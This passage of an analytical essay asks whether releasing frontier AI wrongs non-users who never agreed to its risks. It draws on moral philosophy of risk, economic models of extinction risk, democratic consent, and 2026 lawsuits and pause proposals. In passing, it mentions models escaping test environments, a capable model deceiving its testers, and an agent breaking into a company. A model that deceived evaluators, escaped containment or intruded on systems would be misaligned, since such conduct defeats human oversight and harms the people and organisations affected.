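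State governments do not face that problem, and some want similar orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models until they had more safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, not just one company. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reports.

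Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit that other people brought for the opposite reason. It claims that the companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers. Public Citizen has no mandate from those subscribers, just as the developers have none from everyone else.

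A judge will also not decide whether the public has consented. If Public Citizen loses, it may only mean that California's unfair competition law does not cover this kind of risk. If it wins, the order would bind five companies, and Wanjiru would still be exposed to models from developers in China.

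## Does exposing people to risk without their consent wrong them?

Non-users have not agreed to the risks of frontier AI, but this matters much less if developers never needed their agreement. The case that developers did need it rests on a right not to be put at risk:

1. People have a right that others not expose them to serious risk without their agreement.
2. Deploying a frontier model exposes non-users to serious risk.
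3. Non-users have not agreed.
4. Deployment therefore wrongs non-users.

Whether deploying a model exposes people to serious risk depends on what the model can do, since one that can do no more than freely downloadable models adds little danger. Philosophers have argued mostly about the right not to be exposed to risk without consent, because it is hard to describe such a right in a way that forbids playing Russian roulette on someone without also forbidding driving.

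Even if people have a right not to be exposed to risk without their consent, exposing them may not wrong them. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) uses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. A dying man who takes his neighbour's medicine because there is no time to ask infringes her right to her property, but he does not violate it because his reason is good enough. Likewise, developers would wrong non-users only if they lacked a good enough reason for imposing the risk.

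### Does a risk that comes to nothing harm anyone?

In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun does not fire. If the housemate never finds out, it is hard to say what she has lost, but the woman clearly did something wrong. Non-users would be in the housemate's position if a developer released a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and no catastrophe occurred.

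The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that being exposed to a risk is not itself a harm. Steigleder explains the argument with a toxin that makes a quarter of exposed workers ill. In a deterministic world, each worker's body already determines whether he will fall ill. The 25% rate describes the group and reflects what observers don't know about its members, so a worker who was never going to fall ill loses nothing by being exposed. Perry still thinks the exposure can infringe the worker's rights, because his interest in staying healthy gives him a further interest in others not endangering his health.

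Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that a risk can harm people by reducing their autonomy, even if the feared outcome never happens. He compares risks to hidden traps. Someone who crosses a field without stepping on a trap is physically unhurt but had fewer safe paths to choose from. Oberdiek concedes that this argument does not cover every risk, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to a city dweller's autonomy.

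A reviewer for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, doubts that a risk nobody notices reduces autonomy. Bowen adds that the sleeping housemate was not making any choices, and that playing Russian roulette on a baby would be just as wrong even though a baby has no autonomy to lose. These are good objections, and they suggest that an act can wrong people without harming them. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe separates wronging from harming in the case of a drunk driver who narrowly misses an unaware pedestrian.

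The rights argument can therefore hold even if Perry is right about harm. But a non-user who has suffered no harm has no loss for a court to measure when setting compensation.

Deploying a model may have been wrong even if the model turns out to be safe, although Perry's argument might also seem to excuse the developer in that case. Steigleder gives the example of a man who picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at someone and pulls the trigger. The pistol turns out to be empty, but he should not have pulled the trigger, because he had to assume that it might be loaded. A developer that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous should make the same assumption. Similarly, before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Häggström recounts that three physicists found this very unlikely, but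 their report called for more work. Scientists now know that it could not have happened, but the pistol example suggests why that does not settle whether the test was justified.

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) defends a right against being harmed, even by someone who is not at fault. In one of her examples, a man flips a light switch at home and, through a series of unpredictable coincidences, burns his neighbour. Thomson thinks he infringed the neighbour's right, though nobody could blame him. But according to Bowen, Thomson does not accept a separate right against risk.

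Zimmerman (2006), in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, discusses a case from Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" in which Thomson turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson concludes that she ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove. If people have a right not to be harmed but no right not to be put at risk, deployment wrongs at most the people it harms. This standard may be a fair way to judge a release afterwards, but it gives a developer little guidance beforehand, when nobody knows who those people will be.

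### The paralysis objection

Almost everything people do puts someone else at risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking their permission, and traffic kills more than 7,000 American pedestrians a year, or roughly one American in 50,000. Flying also endangers people who aren't on the plane. In 1992, a cargo plane crashed into apartment buildings in Amsterdam and killed 39 people on the ground.

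If everyone had an unlimited right to refuse risks imposed by others, nobody could drive or fly. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that you could stop me from driving through your town and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. If everyone used this right, we would all lose more than we gained in safety.

This objection defeats an unlimited right, but not a limited one. People can accept that drivers don't need permission from pedestrians and still think a driver who races through a crowded market wrongs everyone there. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to limit the right. One applies it only to risks above a threshold. The other allows people to infringe the right sometimes, but requires them to pay compensation when they do.

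### How small does a risk have to be?

If only risks above some threshold required consent, people could use a toaster without asking their neighbours, even though it can start a fire. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a tolerable risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) shows why a low probability of harm is not enough to make imposing a risk permissible. Suppose a man puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, aims it at a stranger and pulls the trigger for fun. The chance of killing the stranger is 1 in 600,000, so a rule permitting risks below 1 in 500,000 would allow it. He still has no right to do it, and a bystander may use force to stop him.

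David McCarthy, whose view Smith discusses, drops the threshold and thinks that every risk, however small, infringes someone's right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. This explains why firing the revolvers is wrong, since fun is not a good enough reason to shoot at someone. It also implies that making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, though wanting toast is enough to justify it. Smith objects that a right would then count for very little.

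Smith's own answer depends on how normal the harm would be as well as how probable. If a toaster burns down a building, there must be an explanation, such as a faulty wire, whereas if the revolver fires, the only explanation is that the loaded chamber came up. For AI, a developer's knowledge of earlier failures would therefore matter a great deal. A first escape from a well-designed test environment needs an explanation. But if models have already escaped and the developer carries on without fixing the environment, anyone should expect another escape.

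A threshold is also useful only if someone can tell whether a risk is above or below it. Hansson notes that studies of common fatal diseases can miss a chemical that kills 1 person in 100, which is 1,000 times the 1-in-100,000 limit. Toxicologists can at least experiment on animals and add a safety margin, but nobody can run a frontier model through enough years of trials to measure how often it would cause a catastrophe.

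### One in a million for 8 billion people

A threshold on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people are exposed. Smith describes a man who can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Using the pond would give his one neighbour a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, while using the river would give each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those two numbers would permit him to use the river but not the pond. But if the million risks are independent, using the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

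A one-in-a-million risk of death to everyone alive means 8,000 expected deaths, but those deaths could come about in very different ways. In the table, everyone has that same chance of dying in a given year, and payments are $750,000 per death, the figure from the earlier budget for an AI injury fund.

| Where the risk comes from | What would probably happen | What could happen | Payments if it did |
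|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate accidents | About 8,000 people die | About the same | $6 billion |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 8 million people | Nobody dies | 8 million people die | $6 trillion |
| A one-in-a-million chance of extinction | Nobody dies | 8 billion people die | Nobody is left to pay or claim |

Developers could pay for the separate accidents with a 3% levy on their combined revenue of $200 billion, but they could not pay for the disaster, even though each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases.

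The average of 8,000 deaths is also a better guide to the separate accidents than to extinction. Hansson explains that planners can rely on averages for road deaths because there are so many crashes that good and bad luck even out. They cannot rely on them for a nuclear war, because good luck elsewhere would not make up for it.

Limiting only the expected number of deaths would be a mistake too. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. Sending in the only qualified repairer would give him a 90% chance of dying, while venting the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance, for a total of ten expected deaths. Sending in the repairer minimises expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be so unfair to him. Any sensible limit on AI risk would therefore have to cover the danger to each person, the expected number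 of deaths and the size of the worst disaster.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and looks for the conditions that override it. Total benefits that exceed total risks are not enough, because a factory could then poison its neighbours whenever its customers gained more than the neighbours lost. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because it would forbid a stranger from driving across town, which puts pedestrians at risk without benefiting them.

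Hansson's solution is to judge the whole system of risks that people impose on one another. When we drive, we each put the other at risk. The risks can also differ, as when we each live near a factory that makes something the other uses. But a society could give all the dangerous jobs to one class and most of the benefits to another, and still leave the workers slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that others may expose a person to risk only as part of an equitable system that works to her advantage.

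This answers the paralysis objection better than a threshold does. It permits ordinary driving but forbids the man with the revolvers from firing, however many he has, because strangers gain nothing from a system that lets people shoot at them for fun.

### Do non-users of AI get a fair exchange?

Suppose a model brings a nurse in Ohio $300 a year in better and cheaper services, and exposes everyone in the world to a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the risk costs each person $10 a year, so the nurse is $290 better off. Wanjiru, the dialysis patient in Nairobi, gets only $5 of benefits. If her life counts for as much as the nurse's, she is $5 worse off. Paying her $5 a year would cancel the loss, but Hansson's rule would give her more, because it entitles her to a fair share of the gains. If the chance of death were 1 in 10,000, the risk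 would cost each person $1,000 a year, and even the nurse would be worse off.

A developer could point out that its own staff run the same risk of extinction, but those staff also get much more in return. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it. An AI executive is in all three groups, whereas Wanjiru is exposed and benefits a little but has no say in the decision.

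Driving is also easier to justify than AI deployment. Most countries require drivers to have a licence and insurance, and a pedestrian can usually become a driver or take a bus. Non-users of AI have no similar assurance of being paid if they are harmed, and they cannot impose a comparable risk on the developers. For people like Wanjiru, the present exchange is probably unfair, even if AI does more good than harm overall. Compulsory insurance and a fund that compensated non-users in every country would make it fairer.

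The answer also depends on what an advantage is measured against. Compared with a world without AI, almost any useful model counts as an advantage. But Wanjiru might be better off with today's AI than with none, and better off still if developers had spent another six months on safeguards. She could reasonably object that developers had a safer option and kept most of what they gained by not taking it.

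### When can payment replace permission?

The philosopher Robert Nozick set out three ways to treat a risky act in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A community can forbid the act, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk, including those who are not harmed.

Nozick gives two reasons not to allow every harmful act on the condition that the victim is compensated. People would fear some acts, such as assault, even if they knew they would be compensated, and nobody would compensate those who were afraid but never attacked. The payment would also be too low. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 for each person it exposes to a risk, and $10 would fully compensate each of them. A non-user might bargain for $50 if the developer needed her permission, but if it only had to compensate her, it would pay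 $10 and keep the other $90.

He also thinks that forbidding a risky act can create a duty to compensate. If a community stops a man with epilepsy from driving, though he might never have had an accident, the people who are safer as a result should compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by helping with taxi fares. By similar reasoning, a government that withdrew a medical AI model to protect the public might owe something to patients who relied on it.

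The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew a related distinction in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). A property rule protects a right by requiring the owner's permission, so anyone who wants your house has to agree on a price with you. A liability rule lets others infringe the right if they pay an amount that a court or official sets, as when a government takes the house to build a road. Some rights, such as the right not to be a slave, are inalienable, so their owner cannot sell them.

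Liability rules are useful when asking everyone for permission would be impossible or when one person could hold out for an enormous sum. Both problems arise with AI. A developer cannot identify in advance which company an agent might break into, and if the developer needed permission from 8 billion people, a single refusal could block a new medicine.

For the financial losses from a data breach, payment can therefore replace permission fairly well. Hugging Face could in principle recover the cost of its staff time and forensic specialists. But this is fair only if someone reliably pays, because a liability rule that victims cannot enforce lets the developer infringe their rights without compensating them.

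Compensation afterwards is a much poorer substitute for permission when the harm is death, because it comes too late for the victim. The developer could instead pay everyone beforehand, as in Nozick's third option. If a life is valued at $10 million, each person would get $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death. That would at least give non-users something in return, but people who would have refused the $10 would still have to take the risk, so it would be a forced sale. Society already accepts imposed risks from driving, usually without compensation, and such risks are easier to defend when they are small and everyone gets a fair share of the benefits.

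No one can be compensated after extinction, and paying people beforehand would still be a problem even if everyone welcomed the money. A person who accepts $10 for a risk to her own life gives up something that belongs to her. If she accepts it for a risk of extinction, she also sells the safety of her neighbours, who may have refused, and of people not yet born. This is a good reason to treat protection from extinction as something no individual can sell, and to leave the decision to some collective process.

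### Häggström on risking everything

Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two members of his family. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks first. When Häggström wrote in August 2025, Sam Altman was about to decide whether to release GPT-5, and had asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives Häggström thought were at stake.

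No such catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5. This does not prove that the risk was acceptable, just as an empty chamber does not excuse the woman who aimed at her housemate and pulled the trigger. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence against a very high risk from models of that kind, but little evidence about more capable ones.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He puts his own at 2%, because humanity faces other threats that advanced AI might help it survive. Häggström gives no figure but says his is far below the present risk, which he puts well above 10%.

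He also warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. To keep the total risk from 35 equally dangerous releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700. If several companies were releasing models, no company could keep the total below the limit by controlling only its own releases.

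Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before deployment, and that their current tests cannot show this. Testers cannot try every situation a model will encounter, and a capable model might deceive them. Testing can also be dangerous, as Hugging Face learned a year after he wrote. But if no test could ever prove that a model was safe enough, this requirement would amount to a ban on frontier models. Häggström would probably accept a ban on the most capable ones, since he calls the companies' current course morally impermissible.

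The taxi comparison makes his case look easier than it is, because the passengers gain only five minutes. If the taxi were an ambulance carrying a patient who would die without the jump, some passengers might agree to it. AI could save many lives, so it is harder to judge whether its expected benefits justify the risk than it is in the taxi case. But the ambulance driver should still ask the other passengers if there is time, and AI developers usually have months to ask the people they would put at risk.

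Häggström accepts that getting consent from everyone individually is not feasible, because giving each person a veto would stop technological progress. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. This would replace the right in the opening argument with a weaker right to a say in the decision, and people who lost the vote would still face the risk. He cites Hansson's view that such an arrangement should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

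### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

If Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction and his neighbour one in a million, they cannot both have the risk they prefer. Cremer and Kemp object to letting a small group of experts settle such disagreements. They want proposals for reducing existential risk to go through citizens' assemblies and then need approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk.

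This objection is directed at researchers, most of whom can only give advice. It is stronger against developers, who decide what to release and profit from it. A board that approves a model with a 1% chance of catastrophe has in effect decided for everyone else how much risk is acceptable.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that democratic decisions are likely to be more accurate. They cite theoretical work and computer simulations in which a diverse group solved problems better than a less diverse group whose members were individually more accurate. That is weak support for letting citizens estimate the chance that a model will escape, because the companies hold most of the evidence. It would make more sense for independent experts to estimate the risk and for citizens to decide how much of it to accept.

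Even the experts' estimates would depend partly on values. Cremer and Kemp point out that some definitions of existential risk include a future in which humanity lives sustainably for a billion years but makes no major technological progress. An expert who used that definition might count a long pause in AI development as a danger, while a citizen content with today's technology would see it as a precaution. An assembly would therefore need to decide what counts as a catastrophe before anyone estimated its probability.

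Measures against AI risk can also endanger people without their consent. Cremer and Kemp discuss an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a world in which individuals could easily build weapons of mass destruction. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials could send police or drones to stop anyone who seemed dangerous. A government could abuse such a system long after the original threat had passed. If citizens deserve a say in whether a company may risk their lives, they also deserve one before a government adopts measures that threaten their freedom.

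## Can deployment be justified without everyone's consent?

A developer could accept that most people have not agreed to the risk and still argue that it may deploy its models. It might claim that non-users would agree if they thought about it properly, or that the expected benefits justify the risk even if non-users would not agree. It might also claim that an elected government has the authority to accept the risk for them, or that rival developers would build the same models anyway. People use similar arguments to defend vaccination programmes, new roads and armies, so these are more than excuses invented by AI companies.

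### Would everyone agree if they thought about it?

Scanlon's contractualism, which Kumar applied to future people, offers a careful version of hypothetical consent. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon compares the strongest objection that any one person has to permitting an act with the strongest that any one person has to forbidding it. If the objection to permitting it is stronger, the person who has that objection can reasonably reject a principle that allows the act, and the act is wrong. Many people's small objections do not add up to outweigh one person's stronger objection, as in Curran's example of the driverless train.

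Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, applies this test ex ante, to people's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces a vaccine, and it can produce only one of two. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of a full recovery and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Frick thinks the government may choose the second, even though about 1,000 children will die, because a guardian who cared only about one child would choose it for that child.

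A developer could say the same about a model that improves everyone's prospects. Whether a model does so depends on who stands to gain. Suppose a new model would either improve medicine or kill everyone at once. A sick man of 80 and a healthy child would each gain ten years from better medicine. Wanjiru, the dialysis patient in Nairobi, would gain about five weeks, because few of the new treatments would reach her hospital.

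| Person | Years left without the model | Years left if all goes well | Average change at a 1% risk | Average change at a 20% risk | Highest risk that leaves them better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick man of 80 | 2 | 12 | +9.9 years | +7.6 years | 83% |
| Healthy child | 75 | 85 | +9.2 years | −7.0 years | 12% |
| Wanjiru | 20 | 20.1 | −0.1 years | −3.9 years | 0.5% |

At a 1% risk, Wanjiru is slightly worse off, so not everyone would agree out of self-interest. If the developer could guarantee her the new treatments and they gave her ten extra years too, she would be better off at any risk below 33%. Hypothetical consent is therefore a much better argument for deploying a model whose benefits reach poor countries.

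Frick's approach compares the strongest claims on each side, so it does not require everyone to gain. If claims depend only on expected years of life, the sick man's 9.9 years easily outweigh Wanjiru's five weeks. But at a 20% risk, his 7.6 years also outweigh the child's loss of 7.0. The developer could then release the model for his sake even if every child in the world would be worse off, because the approach does not add their losses together. A contractualist could avoid this result by giving more weight to a claim not to be killed than to a claim to be rescued, but the sick man's claim would then justify much less risk.

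### What can anyone say to the people who die?

Victims have a stronger complaint if a risk is judged ex post, by what happens to people, than if it is judged ex ante, by their prospects beforehand. Suppose AI agents make services cheaper for everyone but cause many separate accidents, which kill about 8,000 people a year. The developer cannot name the victims in advance, but it can be almost certain that there will be some. Their prospects were good beforehand, but they died so that other people could pay a little less. Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the ex ante view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge risks ex post instead.

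An awkward implication is that the permissible choice can depend on whether anyone knows who will be harmed. Suppose the second vaccine fails only in children with a certain gene. If doctors know which 1,000 children have it, those children's guardians will object, and the government must choose the first vaccine. If doctors have not tested anyone, every guardian will accept the second, even though the same children would die under it either way. A developer could likewise have a reason not to find out which hospitals its agents are most likely to disrupt.

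In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer proposes reducing a person's complaint only when the outcome is objectively uncertain, not when it is settled but unknown. A child with the gene would have a full complaint even if nobody had tested for it. The proposal fits some AI risks well, such as a hidden fault in a trained model that is bound to disable one type of hospital computer.

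Defenders of the ex ante view reply that ex post objections would rule out too much. Air travel will certainly kill somebody, and for most passengers, missing a particular flight would be a much smaller loss than a victim's death. An ex post contractualist can answer that living without any air travel would be a much larger burden than missing one flight. That seems right, but then whether deploying an AI model is justified depends on how much people would lose without that particular model, which may be little if last year's model is nearly as good.

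The choice between these views also affects who is compensated for harm. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of risky but useful activities should receive reasonable compensation. If the odds were fair beforehand, someone who is later harmed seems to have no complaint. A developer that relied on hypothetical consent to justify a release could use the same reasoning to avoid paying for accidents. But people choosing terms in advance would probably ask for compensation, much as they buy insurance, so a developer that claims their agreement should have to provide it.

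The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract does not bind anyone, because nobody has made it. Contractualists can accept this, since they use hypothetical agreement to decide whether an act is justifiable, not to prove that people have consented. But hypothetical agreement is most useful when the people affected cannot answer, as with an unconscious patient. Pollsters can ask people about AI, and most Americans have said they want slower or safer development.

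### How much extinction risk is economic growth worth?

An economist might skip agreement altogether and ask whether the benefits are worth the danger. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but could end humanity in any year that it runs. Let *g* be the growth rate and *δ* the yearly chance of extinction. Let *c* be each person's yearly consumption and *v*(*c*) the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is best to keep running the AI until

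*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, *g* / *δ* is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g* / *δ* is only 5, which is already below *v*, so society should never start. Jones says both risk figures are made up, so the result is useful mainly for showing how much the decision depends on the yearly risk, which nobody knows.

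Whether deployment is justified also depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if *γ* is 3, a quarter as much. At a 1% yearly risk and *γ* = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At *γ* = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

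Jones also considers a single decision to adopt an AI, where all the danger comes at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the columns with longer lives, AI halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
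|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Fastest (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. Longer lives justify far more risk, because people would be accepting a chance of death in return for a chance of living longer. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medical advances than on wealth.

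Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. For *γ* = 2 and infinite income, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if lifespans increase, because later generations would live longer too.

The model has a single planner who chooses for everybody, which hides a disagreement that matters for consent. Poorer people gain more from extra income, so they should be more willing to gamble. With *γ* = 2, an American who consumes half the average would want to run the 10%-growth AI for more than five years even at a 2% yearly risk, accepting a total extinction risk of about 10%. An average American would accept none. They can't both get what they want, because extinction would kill them both. The model also assumes the same growth rate for everyone, but Wanjiru has no reason to gamble on growth that might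 never reach her.

Jones acknowledges other omissions. The planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, although many people think extinction is worse. The model also leaves out the options of spending money on safety or waiting until the risk falls. A 2025 paper by Jones found that spending at least 1% of economic output a year on reducing the risk could be worthwhile, even if future generations counted for nothing. If so, to justify a 4% risk, a developer has to show both that the benefits are larger and that it could not have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.

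### Is building superintelligence like risky surgery?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work made many people worry about extinction, now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that waiting is dangerous too. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but without one the disease will probably kill him soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

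In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

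Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In a basic version without discounting, if research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. After that, another year of research would save fewer people than would die while waiting. At that rate, the wait is about eight months starting from a 20% risk and about nine years starting from 50%. If research halved the risk every year, it would be worth waiting until the risk was about 3%.

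More detailed versions take into account that most people would not stake their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left. In these versions, the best policy is often to move quickly until superintelligence is ready, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment while researchers test the real system. Bostrom also argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that prioritises the worst off should therefore move faster.

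Bostrom does not offer this as a complete case for any policy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive today, and an online posting of it includes a warning that other important factors would affect the best date overall. The arithmetic alone would also justify some terrible choices. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would raise the average from 40 years to 42.

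The comparison with surgery is also weak because a surgeon needs the patient's consent. A competent adult can refuse an operation even if it would raise her life expectancy. Surgeons may treat an unconscious patient without consent in an emergency, but by Bostrom's own calculations, there are often months or years to ask for it.

This operation would also have 8 billion patients, and either all of them have it or none do. Bostrom could reply that letting the unwilling refuse would leave the willing to die, and that nobody has agreed to that either. This is a serious point, because a rule that always favours waiting also determines who lives.

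Medicine and law nevertheless treat the two groups differently. In *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), a man dying of a bone marrow disease asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin donate marrow. The judge thought the refusal was morally indefensible but would not order the procedure, and the man died soon afterwards. If a dying man has no right to his cousin's bone marrow, it is hard to see how he could have a right to risk everyone else's lives. He does have a right to risk his own life, so the surgery comparison works much better for giving him an experimental drug designed by an AI model than for launching a system that might kill other people.

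### Can an elected government accept the risk for everyone?

Democracies regularly expose people to risks that some of them voted against. A government can raise a speed limit or build a nuclear plant even if 40% of voters object. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that democratic decisions have authority because they treat citizens who disagree as equals, and that someone who ignores a fair vote acts as if their own judgement counted for more than other people's.

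This argument could justify deployment after a real decision by a legislature, but it also counts against leaving the decision to developers, as the United States has mostly done. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because an elected president took part, the accord has more democratic backing than a company's own policy. But Congress did not vote on it, and the companies' promise to supervise themselves does not settle how much risk the public should bear.

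Even Congress could consent only on behalf of Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. If it accepted a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths, about 7.7 million of them abroad. The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that if everyone whom a decision might affect deserves a vote, almost everyone should vote on almost everything. That is unworkable for most decisions, but a decision to risk human extinction is one of the few that affect everyone.

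Governments often expose foreigners to danger without giving them a vote, and a developer could reasonably ask why AI should be different. But governments have sometimes accepted limits on this. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country that plans a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify its neighbours, share its assessment and consult them, though they cannot veto the project. A similar rule for AI would let Kenya see a developer's test results and object before a release. That would give Wanjiru's government some influence, though much less than a vote would.

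Irreversible risks raise a different problem. People who lose a vote can normally try to win the next one. Germany, for example, promoted nuclear power for decades but closed its last plants in 2023. Nobody could reverse a decision that led to human extinction. Some smaller decisions are also permanent, such as releasing an open model. The developer cannot recall it once people have copied it, whereas it could switch off a model running on its own servers.

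A supporter of deployment could point out that governments already make permanent decisions, since soldiers killed in war do not come back. But the survivors can remove the government that started the war. The more of the electorate a decision could kill, the fewer people would be left to do this, and the less a simple majority is enough to justify it. A legislature could therefore require a larger majority for releases that nobody could undo, and approve other models for a limited time.

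### Would someone else build it anyway?

Developers often say that their own restraint would achieve little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also argues that a careful company can improve the whole industry by showing that safer practices are possible and attracting staff who care about them. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

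The argument depends on how the careful company affects its rivals. Suppose a careless rival's model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful company releases its own model with a 1% chance, it adds to that danger, and the total rises to about 4%. If the careful company's example then persuades the rival to halve its risk, the total falls to about 2.5%, which is lower than the 3% risk without the careful company. If competition instead leads the rival to cut corners and its risk rises to 4%, the total is about 5%. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on safety but also speeds up the field.

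The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone more enthusiastic about the work. Williams thought it was not obvious that George should accept. Even if George has a good reason to take the job, the people the weapons might kill have not consented. At most, his reason justifies staying in the job for as long as he is actually slowing the work down.

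### The proposals to slow down together

In 2026, developers began to propose limits that would also apply to their rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) contains Anthropic's first plan. OpenAI's ideas appear in its own *People must remain in control of the future*, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), and in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

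| Proposal | What it involves | Who had committed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's, then shared limits among companies in democracies, then talks with authoritarian governments | Anthropic, to the evaluators |
| OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, November | Industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text | Nobody; a proposal for the industry |
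| OpenAI's leaders, November 30 | Agreed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards before each increase | Nobody; a proposal for the industry |
| Anthropic, November 30 | A law requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators and limits on how fast AI improves itself | Anthropic, to some first steps |

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

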